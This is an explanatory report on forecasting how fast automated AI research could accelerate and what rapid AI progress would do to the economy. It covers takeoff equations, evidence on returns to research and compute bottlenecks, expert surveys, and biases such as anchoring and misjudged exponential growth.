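At the CSET workshop in July 2025, participants often talked past one another because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe four:

- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of the research, and faster progress soon removes each new bottleneck. Productivity rises tenfold, then a hundredfold.
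- **Fizzle:** AI does a growing share of the research, but each improvement contributes too little to the next one, so AI's abilities level off early.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI speeds up coding and experiments but can't do other work, such as devising new research programmes. That work limits the overall pace.
- **Expanding pie:** Progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do. Research may go very fast, but people remain central to it.

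The same equation can produce explosive growth or growth that peters out, depending on its inputs. It assumes that AI supplies all the research labour, which is not the case in the other two pictures.

### The equation for fully automated research

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing power, and let E be research labour. Chan and colleagues use an equation that is equivalent to this:

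growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If λ is lower, doubling the number less than doubles the pace, because researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly research gets harder. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress at half the pace once efficiency has doubled.

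When AI does all the research, doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. E is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Here c is a constant, and r, the returns to research effort, is λ ÷ β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the harder problems, and slows down if r is below 1.

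Suppose λ is 1 and r is 1.5, which makes β two-thirds. When efficiency doubles, twice as many researchers face problems that are 2^(2/3), or 1.59, times as hard, so the pace of research rises by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.59, or 1.26. After ten doublings, efficiency is about a thousand times as high and research is ten times as fast.

If efficiency is growing sixfold a year at the start, which is close to recent estimates, the ten doublings take about a year and a half:

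| r (with λ = 1) | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten | Pace at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.1 months | 16 days | 1.5 years | 10 times the starting pace |
| 1 | 4.6 months | 4.6 months | 3.9 years | Unchanged |
| 0.75 | 5.2 months | 3.5 years | 15 years | A tenth of the starting pace |

Ines's forecast of no speed-up requires r to be very close to 1, or something outside the equation to hold research back. With r at 1.5, research reaches three times its starting pace after about 13 months and ten times its starting pace less than five months later. If Paul expects the speed-up to stop at threefold, he needs to explain why.

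Two forecasters can also agree on r but disagree about timing, which an organiser who asks only about r will miss. For example, if λ is 0.5 and β is one-third, r is still 1.5, but the tenfold acceleration takes three years.

The table starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump from adding millions of AI researchers. It also treats better AI researchers as equivalent to more of them, an assumption Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable.

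### Diminishing returns and the value of r

The US took seven decades to increase its number of researchers a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues think that fully automated AI research could achieve the same increase in months or years. Whether this increase would outweigh the growing difficulty of research depends on r.

The main evidence on r for AI comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). The paper's central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two intervals include values below 1, so the data can't rule out a fizzle.

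Chan and colleagues average the central estimates across the three areas and get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With those values, progress becomes ten times as fast in about 17 months, at which point a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

These estimates could be too high because computing power grew alongside software in the years they cover. Some software improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help far more in large training runs than in small ones. Part of the gain credited to software may therefore depend on the growth in computing power, which would not continue at the same rate in a software-only explosion.

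The estimates could also be too low, because most of them leave out improvements made after the main training run. If a brilliant researcher can do things that no number of mediocre ones can, better AI researchers would also add more than the equation assumes. The measure of labour could bias the estimates in either direction. Ho and Whitfill count the people who have published in a field, which leaves out outsiders whose ideas the field borrowed.

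With r at 1.5, the equation gives infinite efficiency after 20 months, so it must fail at some point. Economists have tested such equations on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in the table. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes that efficiency could rise by a factor of between a million and ten million billion before reaching its limits. If so, the thousandfold rise in the example is well below those limits.

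### Computing power for experiments

The equation has no term for computing power, although researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A common way to add it is to treat research effort as the product of computing power and labour, each raised to an exponent. If the exponent on labour is one-third, doubling the number of researchers without adding computing power raises research effort by only 26%.

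With that change, AI progress could slow down instead of accelerating. According to a summary of Ho and Whitfill's article on the Effective Altruism Forum, the change cuts the returns to labour by about a factor of three, which puts them below 1. Dividing the range of 1.2 to 1.9 by three gives about 0.4 to 0.6.

Another formula from economics sets a stricter limit, because past a certain point extra labour can't make up for a lack of computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a version in which even unlimited superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. A panellist could accept this limit, which would rule out endless acceleration, and still expect research to go ten times as fast for a while.

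In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two versions of such a formula to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how well labour can replace computing power. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms alone wouldn't solve the problem, because they reduce the computing power needed for the experiments and the training runs by the same proportion.

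Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that way. Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at it. But some ideas that work in small systems fail in large ones.

In a 2026 survey of OpenAI staff, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their best coding agents for three months. In a separate question, they would give up 40% of the team's staff. This suggests that computing power was somewhat harder to spare than colleagues. Ho and Whitfill want stronger evidence and propose experiments that assign computing budgets at random. An AI company could run one by giving similar teams different budgets and comparing their progress.

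### Tasks that resist automation

Under Amdahl's law, cutting the human share of the work from a tenth to a twentieth raises the maximum speed-up from tenfold to twentyfold. Forecasters therefore need to estimate how quickly the human share will shrink. In theory, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause explosive growth despite the bottleneck of remaining human work, but Chan and colleagues say there are no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

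Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested one candidate. They took a central research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an AI agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate funds for experiments. At least one author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

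The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. But they dropped good ideas after weak tests on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

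Twelve collaborators had forecast the results, with a median 30% chance of a "weak accept" or better, so the rejections were not very surprising. Their forecasts about engineering were less accurate, as nine of the eleven who answered that question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but neither agent did.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design. The researchers repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

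Even if the result is right, it may matter less than it seems, because AI companies could make a lot of progress by improving things they can measure, such as the speed of training code, without producing research a conference would accept. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much advanced AI development depends on open-ended research.

Newer systems do better on the shorter tasks that companies measure. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

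The weakness in new ideas also appeared in a larger study from late 2026. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that 936 AI agents spent 12 weeks choosing hypotheses within broad themes that people had set, running experiments and criticising each other's work. Their papers scored higher than recent human ones for rigour and clarity, but lower for novelty and significance. Only 20% introduced a new method, concept or type of problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. AI models supplied at least some of the ratings, so the scores may partly reflect the qualities AI models rate highly.

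### Long training runs

In the example with r at 1.5, the last four of the ten doublings together take about three months, or about as long as one large training run. The equation therefore assumes that a company can use each improvement almost at once, which it couldn't do if every improvement needed a new training run.

Companies can avoid part of the delay by improving an existing model with further training or better tools. More efficient training also shortens the wait: with a thousandfold gain in efficiency, a run that now takes 90 days would take just over two hours on the same computers. But that run would only produce a system as capable as today's, and a company trying to build a much better one might still choose a long run. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these delays would slow an intelligence explosion.

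A panellist who relies on this objection should say how long each generation of AI will take to train and how much better it will be than the last. Four generations a year could still bring very fast progress if each is a large enough improvement.

### Have discoveries sped up?

Another way to check the forecasts is to look for faster progress in research results. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compares public records of discoveries before and after the start of 2026. The clearest change was in finding software security flaws. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 disclosed flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026.

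In mathematics, METR saw some acceleration but found it hard to measure. Monthly submissions of papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, roughly doubled between January and July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. AI also helped solve three problems from well-known lists that year.

The records closest to A in the equation measure improvements in algorithms. METR looked at seven of these and found no clear acceleration in any of them. The seven included a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware.

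METR suggests several explanations. People may have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws, or AI may be better at that work. AI companies may also be keeping their best algorithms secret. METR later found a faster rise in benchmark scores at Anthropic, which fits with hidden progress in algorithms, but scores can also rise for other reasons.

METR's records end before the autumn of 2026, when AI companies published a series of new algorithms found by their models. A breakthrough in theoretical computer science doesn't necessarily make AI training cheaper, so someone would need to update the records to see whether the pace has changed.

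Even a clear acceleration in AI progress wouldn't show what caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, apparently driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique like that can speed up progress without any feedback loop. METR adds in a July 2026 note that faster progress shows up only after a company has built the improved model, and that attributing the speedup to automated research requires estimating how much people and extra computing power contributed.

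### Why new data may not settle the dispute

At the CSET workshop, people who expected fast progress and people who expected a plateau could each reconcile their view with evidence against it. Toner and colleagues give the example of AI models that struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. To someone expecting slow progress, this suggested that the models lacked general intelligence. Someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that the models would catch up once developers improved the tools.

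Forecasters can also interpret evidence of success differently. If AI takes over more research tasks, one forecaster may expect this to speed up the automation of the rest, while another may think those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so AI is only reaching its limits sooner.

The shadow evaluations also fit both Ruth's and Omar's forecasts. Ruth can point to the rejected papers and argue that automation will stall at research judgement, while Omar can point to the engineering, which had seemed a serious obstacle in 2024, and argue that judgement will be automated next.

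Toner and colleagues still want more data, and suggest tracking how quickly AI moves up a ladder of research tasks, from engineering through running experiments and generating ideas to setting strategy. When they wrote the report, they knew of no benchmarks for the last two. Clear evidence of progress on those tasks may come only shortly before AI can do all of the research, which would leave a panel little time to revise its forecasts.

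Organisers can make new evidence more useful by asking forecasters in advance how they would interpret it. Before the next shadow evaluation, for example, Ruth and Omar could each write down how an accepted paper or another rejection would change their forecast. If neither result would change either forecast, the organisers should look for a different test.

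## Forecasting what rapid AI progress would do to the economy

Sarma and colleagues point out that AI could advance quickly inside laboratories with no immediate effect on the economy. This could happen if AI systems take over AI research in 2031, as Omar expects, and make it five times as fast. Many superforecasters in the METR and FRI pilot also accepted faster AI progress but doubted that it would transform society. A panel therefore needs separate questions about the pace of AI progress and its effects.

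Researchers at FRI, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities asked both questions between October 2025 and February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The survey took about eight hours on average. The economists who took part were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers to correct for this.

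### What the panel forecast

The survey reused LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI's abilities at the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can assist in any home or factory in the world. The instructions warned that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties might delay adoption.

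This time, FRI asked for the probability that a future expert panel would choose each scenario as the best match. The economists gave the slow scenario 38.6% on average, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%.

Participants then forecast the US economy, first overall and then on the assumption that each scenario had come true. These are the economists' medians:

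| | Recent level | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Growth in total factor productivity per year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

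The growth rates are averages over the five years before each date. Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

In the rapid scenario, the economists expected unemployment of only 6%, because most displaced workers would stop looking for work. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in labor force participation by 2050, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. The AI experts gave the highest median forecast for economic growth in the late 2040s, at 5.3% a year. No group's median came near the 30% a year that some writers on AI have discussed.

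An economist who gives rapid AI progress a 14% chance, and expects 30% growth if it happens, can still give a median forecast of 2.5% overall, because ordinary growth remains much more likely. An overall forecast of 2.5% therefore doesn't show that an economist ignored rapid progress. The forecasts that assume rapid progress are better evidence of what economists expect it to do to growth.

### Do economists disagree about AI or about its effects?

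The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasts of AI's economic impact differ mainly because people expect different rates of AI progress. To test this, Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers and pooled the distributions. They then divided the variance of the result, a measure of its spread, into four parts. For GDP growth up to 2030, the shares were:

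| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from each economist's uncertainty about their own forecast. Disagreement between economists accounts for only 16.4% of it, and about 98% of that disagreement is about the effects of a given pace of AI progress. The results for 2050 are similar: disagreement about effects accounts for 19.4% of the spread, and disagreement about the pace accounts for 0.3%.

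A summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) attributes 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI's capabilities. That figure is too high, because it includes each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

The method also makes disagreement about AI look smaller than it is. It combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so an economist sure of slow progress and one sure of moderate progress count as agreeing about AI, and any difference between their growth forecasts counts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the rapid scenario, since two people can accept it but imagine different levels of AI ability, though they think this had a limited effect.

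The result also depends on the economists' modest growth forecasts. The published figures imply that, on average, they expected rapid progress to add about one percentage point to annual growth up to 2030. With an effect that small, disagreement about whether rapid progress will happen can't make the growth forecasts differ much. But the variance from this disagreement rises with the square of the effect. If the economists had expected rapid progress to add seven points, disagreement about the pace would have contributed about fifty times as much variance, making it roughly as important as disagreement about effects. So if they underestimate what rapid progress would do, the split also understates how much their disagreement about the pace of AI progress matters.

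### What faster growth amounts to

At 3% a year, an economy doubles in about 23 years. At 10%, it doubles in about 7.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 years | 1.6 times |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.8 times |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 2 times |
| 10% | 7 years | 6.7 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 190 times |

Karger and colleagues calculate that the economists' rapid-scenario forecasts imply a US GDP of $54.7 trillion in 2050, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion implied by their overall forecasts. If GDP grew 10% a year from 2030, it would reach about $180 trillion in 2050.

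The $54.7 trillion figure depends on growth in years that the survey didn't ask about. Participants forecast growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, and the researchers assumed that it would change steadily in between. An economist who expected five years of 15% growth in the late 2030s, followed by a return to 3.5%, would have given the same answers as one who never expected a boom, even though those five years would double the economy. Asking for the size of the economy in 2050 would have distinguished these forecasts.

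The earlier period has a different problem, which is that it ends about a year before the date for which the scenario describes AI. An economist who forecast average growth of 3.3% might have expected growth to take off just as the period ended, with 2.5% in each of the first four years and 6.6% in 2029.

### Why growth might stay modest

Leading economists' views vary far more widely than the panel's medians. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who projects that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios include GDP growth of 18% a year.

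The most common reason the surveyed economists gave for modest growth was slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. Firms first have to retrain staff and reorganise their work, and official statistics miss much of that investment. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls this pattern a "productivity J-curve", in which measured gains come only after large investments. GDP also leaves out most of what AI might do for people at home, such as teaching a child or planning a holiday.

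Regulation can delay adoption further. A robot surgeon might be better than any human, but hospitals couldn't use it until regulators approved it and someone accepted liability for its mistakes.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that some economists also cited physical limits, such as the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

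Economic theory partly supports these doubts. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews models in which a few tasks that are hard to improve, called "weak links", hold back growth even when AI automates much of production and research. But it also covers a model in which growth can explode despite such bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), physical capital replaces human thinking as the main bottleneck once AI no longer needs people, but growth probably still accelerates.

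People who expect AI to have enormous effects can also forecast low growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, who expected growth of 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. Some of the surveyed economists mentioned that war, social collapse or human extinction could slow growth in the rapid scenario.

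### Why the forecasts may be too low

The rapid scenario removes some of these limits. It includes robots as well as software, and it requires AI to be as cheap and reliable as the people who do the work now. A firm that ignored such a system would risk losing business to competitors that used it. Unlike electric motors, AI in this scenario could help install itself and redesign factories around itself.

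The potential gain is large because so much of the economy consists of paid work. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that automating ordinary jobs would raise output much more than automating research alone, and might make growth ten or more times as fast as today. Epoch estimates that a 1% increase in labour raises US output by about 0.6%. By that rule, doubling the workforce with AI and robots would raise output by about 52%, even without more capital. Over twenty years, that would add about two percentage points to annual growth, twice as much as the economists expected from the rapid scenario by the late 2040s. The workforce could grow by much more than that, because companies can copy AI systems and manufacture robots. However, the rule would overstate the gain if the new workers lacked buildings, materials or energy.

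*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models the US economy up to 2030 under three sets of assumptions, without assigning them probabilities. In the most extreme case, AI can help with half of all tasks, people use it for 60% of the work it could do, and GDP is growing at 15.4% a year by the start of 2030. This growth occurs without any advance in robotics and with almost no contribution from faster research.

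The 15.4% is growth in the final year, whereas the economists forecast a five-year average. Averaged over five years, growth is about 8% in the extreme case and about 3.7% in the middle case, which Korinek and colleagues call "substantial". The economists' 3.3% forecast for the rapid scenario is therefore close to the middle case.

Slow adoption could explain that. If AI could help with half of all tasks but people used it for only 20% of that work, it would affect 10% of tasks, slightly fewer than the 12% in the middle case. Someone who fully accepts the rapid scenario could therefore still reasonably forecast growth of 3.3% up to 2030.

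The forecast for the late 2040s is harder to defend on those grounds. By then, firms would have had almost twenty years to adopt systems that already matched or surpassed people at most work in 2030. The economists expected generative AI to assist with 62% of working hours by 2050 in the rapid scenario. They could still be right about growth if the boom had ended by 2045, or if physical limits were severe. Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasters may instead have relied too heavily on the historical data displayed in the survey.

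### Did the economists accept the scenario?

Even specialists find it difficult to accept an assumption for the length of a survey. Cunningham (2026) writes in *Taking AGI Literally* that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking himself what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. When he did, he concluded that things would "go bananas".

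Other survey answers suggest that economists didn't fully apply the rapid scenario. They ranked occupations by how much employment would change by 2030, and assuming rapid progress made no statistically clear difference to which ones they expected to grow. This is weak evidence, because each participant ranked only ten of the 43 groups. For 2050, the economists expected white-collar workers to make up about 20% of the labour force in the rapid scenario, almost the same as today, even though AI in that scenario surpasses every paralegal, clerk and freelance software engineer. But firms might keep their white-collar staff and give them different work.

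Karger and colleagues found from participants' written reasons that those who departed from the scenario usually assumed robots would improve more slowly than it specifies. This assumption removes the part of the scenario that would do most to ease a shortage of physical labour.

An organiser can sort such reasons by whether they accept the assumption:

| Reason for expecting modest growth | Does it accept the rapid scenario? |
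|---|---|
| "Hospitals will take ten years to approve the robots." | Yes, it concerns adoption. |
| "Robots will still be too clumsy for most factories." | No, the scenario says they can do the work. |
| "AI will make too many mistakes for firms to trust it." | No, the scenario says it is as reliable as people. Firms might still distrust it without good reason. |
| "There won't be enough power plants to run it everywhere." | Yes, it concerns how many copies can run. |
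| "No rich country has ever grown by 10% a year." | Unclear. The forecaster should say what would prevent it this time. |

Follow-up questions can then remove the limits one at a time. Suppose an economist, Maria, forecasts 3.5% growth in the rapid scenario because firms will be slow to adopt AI. The organiser asks her to assume that by 2035 firms use AI for most of the work it can do. If she raises her forecast to 9%, slow adoption was the limit behind her forecast. If she stays at 3.5% and mentions electricity, the organiser can ask her to assume plenty of it. If she keeps the same forecast as each limit is removed and can't name another, she is probably forecasting from the economy she knows rather than the rapid scenario.

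## Recognising anchoring and status-quo bias

Several errors could lead Maria to base her forecast on the economy she knows. If the survey displayed past growth rates, she may have stayed close to those numbers. She may find a familiar economy easier to believe in, or she may accept that growth could speed up but misjudge how quickly it compounds. Psychologists have studied these errors separately, and correcting each one requires a different change to the survey.

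### Anchoring on a number

Anchoring occurs when a number people have already seen pulls their later estimate towards it. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), describe an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

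An anchor can also come from a forecaster's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The median answer was 2,250. Students who saw the same numbers in ascending order, starting with 1 × 2 × 3, gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little.

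Anchoring can make forecasts of a fast takeoff too high or too low. Most people in one study preferred betting on drawing seven red marbles in a row, with a 90% chance each time, to betting on a single draw with a 50% chance. The chance of drawing seven reds is only 48%, but people start from the 90% and don't adjust down far enough. A forecaster who thinks each step towards an intelligence explosion is likely could overestimate the chance of the whole chain in the same way. People also underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen, so a forecaster who can think of five unlikely routes to a fast takeoff may underestimate their combined probability.

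### Preferring things as they are

In forecasting, status-quo bias means expecting more continuity than the evidence supports, but the founding experiments were about choices, not forecasts. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students a set of hypothetical decisions. In one, the students chose among four ways to invest an inheritance. When the inheritance was in cash, 32% chose municipal bonds. The share was 47% when much of the money was already in those bonds and 21% when it was in one of the other investments. Across all the decisions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimate that describing one of two otherwise equally popular options as the current arrangement gives it 59% of the choices.

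*Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the decisions with several hundred Americans online and found strong support for the bias in three. But choosing to keep an investment is different from predicting that the world will stay the same, since people can want to keep something, such as a job, and still expect to lose it.

The question closest to forecasting asked students to divide water between a town and farmers during a drought. Students who read that the last commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet gave it 153,000 on average, and those who read 300,000 gave it 200,000. Even this result might reflect anchoring rather than status-quo bias, because the status quo was stated as a number. To show that AI experts expect too much continuity, we need evidence from forecasts.

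### Misjudging compound growth

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period. If a pollution index reads 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years and keeps growing at that rate, it will reach about 22,000 five years later. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extrapolate series like this. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

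Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), summarise the errors with a formula. If the true yearly growth factor is *e*^*b*, most people extrapolate as if it were roughly *e*^(0.2*b*) when they see numbers and *e*^(0.04*b*) when they see a graph. The pollution index grows 2.7-fold a year, so *b* is 1. A typical person who sees the numbers therefore expects the index to grow 1.22-fold a year and predicts about 400 instead of 22,000. The same person would predict about 180 from a graph.

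A graph of AI progress may therefore make panellists' intuitions worse, and a longer history won't necessarily help. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* found that people did not extrapolate exponential growth better when they were given more data points.

People extrapolate a falling exponential series much better than a rising one. When Timmers and Wagenaar showed students numbers that shrank exponentially, the best quarter of the students extrapolated correctly. One reason may be that most of the fall has already happened in the numbers people see, and the series can't go below zero. An organiser could use this by replacing "algorithms become ten times as efficient each year" with "the computing power needed for a given result falls by 90% each year".

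The students had 30 seconds per problem and were told not to use formal mathematics. An AI researcher with a spreadsheet needn't make the same mistake. Panellists are most likely to make it when a long survey leads them to guess at numbers they could have calculated.

### Three low forecasts with different causes

In March 2026, the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's models was about twelve hours and had been doubling every 3.2 months. Suppose a panel had to forecast the time horizon for March 2027:

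| Forecast | How the forecaster reached it | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | Assumed that nothing would change | Status-quo bias |
| 23 hours | Added the past year's gain of 11 hours again | Misjudging compound growth |
| 50 hours | Started from "Will it exceed 40 hours?" in the question and went up a little | Anchoring |
| 160 hours | Continued the doubling | None of the three |

Ruth expects the present pace to hold, so she would forecast 160 hours. She too expects continuity, but in the rate of growth rather than the level. Calling her forecast conservative would be misleading, because she expects AI to go from a day and a half of work to a month of work within a year.

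A forecaster could also have a good reason for any of the lower answers, such as an expected shortage of chips. So the organiser should ask how the forecaster got the number and then show the doubling arithmetic. A forecaster who moves from 23 hours to 160 after seeing it had probably misjudged the growth. One who stays at 12 needs to explain why the trend would stop.

### What happened to forecasts of energy costs

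Energy technology gives a rare chance to check experts against a long run of rapid improvement. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares expert and simple model forecasts based in earlier years with actual costs in 2019. The models covered the same six technologies and used one of two rules. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, so if it falls 20% per doubling, ten doublings cut it by 89%. Under Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

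The models' ranges captured the 2019 costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central forecasts were closer. But both the models and the experts underestimated progress in almost all the technologies.

Psychological bias can't explain the whole error, because the trend models also erred and a formula has no such bias. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change in the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. Suppose a technology cost 100, a trend model predicted that the cost would fall to 60, experts predicted 80, and it actually fell to 40. The model and the experts share 20 points of error, which could come from events that nobody could have predicted from past data. Bias might explain the experts' other 20 points.

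CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports the researchers' caution that they studied one period and correlated technologies. A policy that makes solar panels cheaper may help batteries too, so the six technologies provide less evidence than six unrelated ones would. Forecasters have also been too optimistic about some climate technologies.

In 2015, a panel of experts expected wind power costs to fall by 35–41% by 2050, but costs then fell far faster than they had predicted. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that in 2020, experts expected a further fall of 37–49% by 2050, which would bring costs to half of what the 2015 panel had predicted. The forecast of the final cost had changed a lot, but the predicted percentage fall was roughly the same, from a much lower starting point.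 Experts who anchored on the current price and subtracted a customary amount would produce this pattern. So would experts who had good reason to think wind still had about as much room to improve, so we can't tell from the two surveys whether anchoring may have shaped the forecasts.

In 2025, *Clean technology cost projections* warned that many cost projections used to plan energy systems were still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

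Some experts may have expected larger falls than they were willing to predict. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" for forecasting an 80% fall in ten years, although solar had already had one. Such a fall takes only a 15% reduction each year. The same pressure was described by the academic who warned that talk of an intelligence explosion could make a researcher look like a crackpot. An organiser can measure this pressure by promising anonymity to a random half of the panel and telling the other half that their names will appear beside their forecasts. A difference between the halves would come from concern about reputation, which better explanations of exponential growth won't fix.

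Experts also give ranges that are too narrow. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that real costs and performance too often fall outside the forecast range. Tversky and Kahneman found the same with general knowledge, where about 30% of the true answers fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. They blame anchoring, in which people start from their best guess and adjust too little in either direction. An expert whose best guess for AGI is 2050 may therefore give too little probability to both 2032 and 2110. Asking for the early and late dates before the best guess may help.

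Another remedy is to ask experts only for what they can judge well. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then use the record of similar technologies to turn the ratings into rates of cost reduction. When they checked the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83–100% of the projected cost range overlapped with actual costs. A takeoff panel could ask AI researchers which research tasks still need people and how much computing power a typical experiment uses, then calculate the compounding with an equation like the one for *r*. However, it would have far fewer similar cases to draw on.

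### When small revisions become a cost

In *Small Steps to Accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied a four-year forecasting tournament of mostly geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters revised their forecasts often and in small steps, while weaker ones often stuck to their first answer or made rare, large changes.

Adjusting a forecast in small steps works when news arrives in small pieces. An opinion poll or a troop movement rarely justifies going from 10% to 60%. But suppose a panellist thinks AI is unlikely to automate research, but that a fast takeoff would probably follow if it did. On learning that AI has taken over research at a company, they may have to raise their forecast of a fast takeoff from 20% to 80% at once. If they never moved more than five percentage points a month, they would need a year to get there, and a fast takeoff might be over by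 then.

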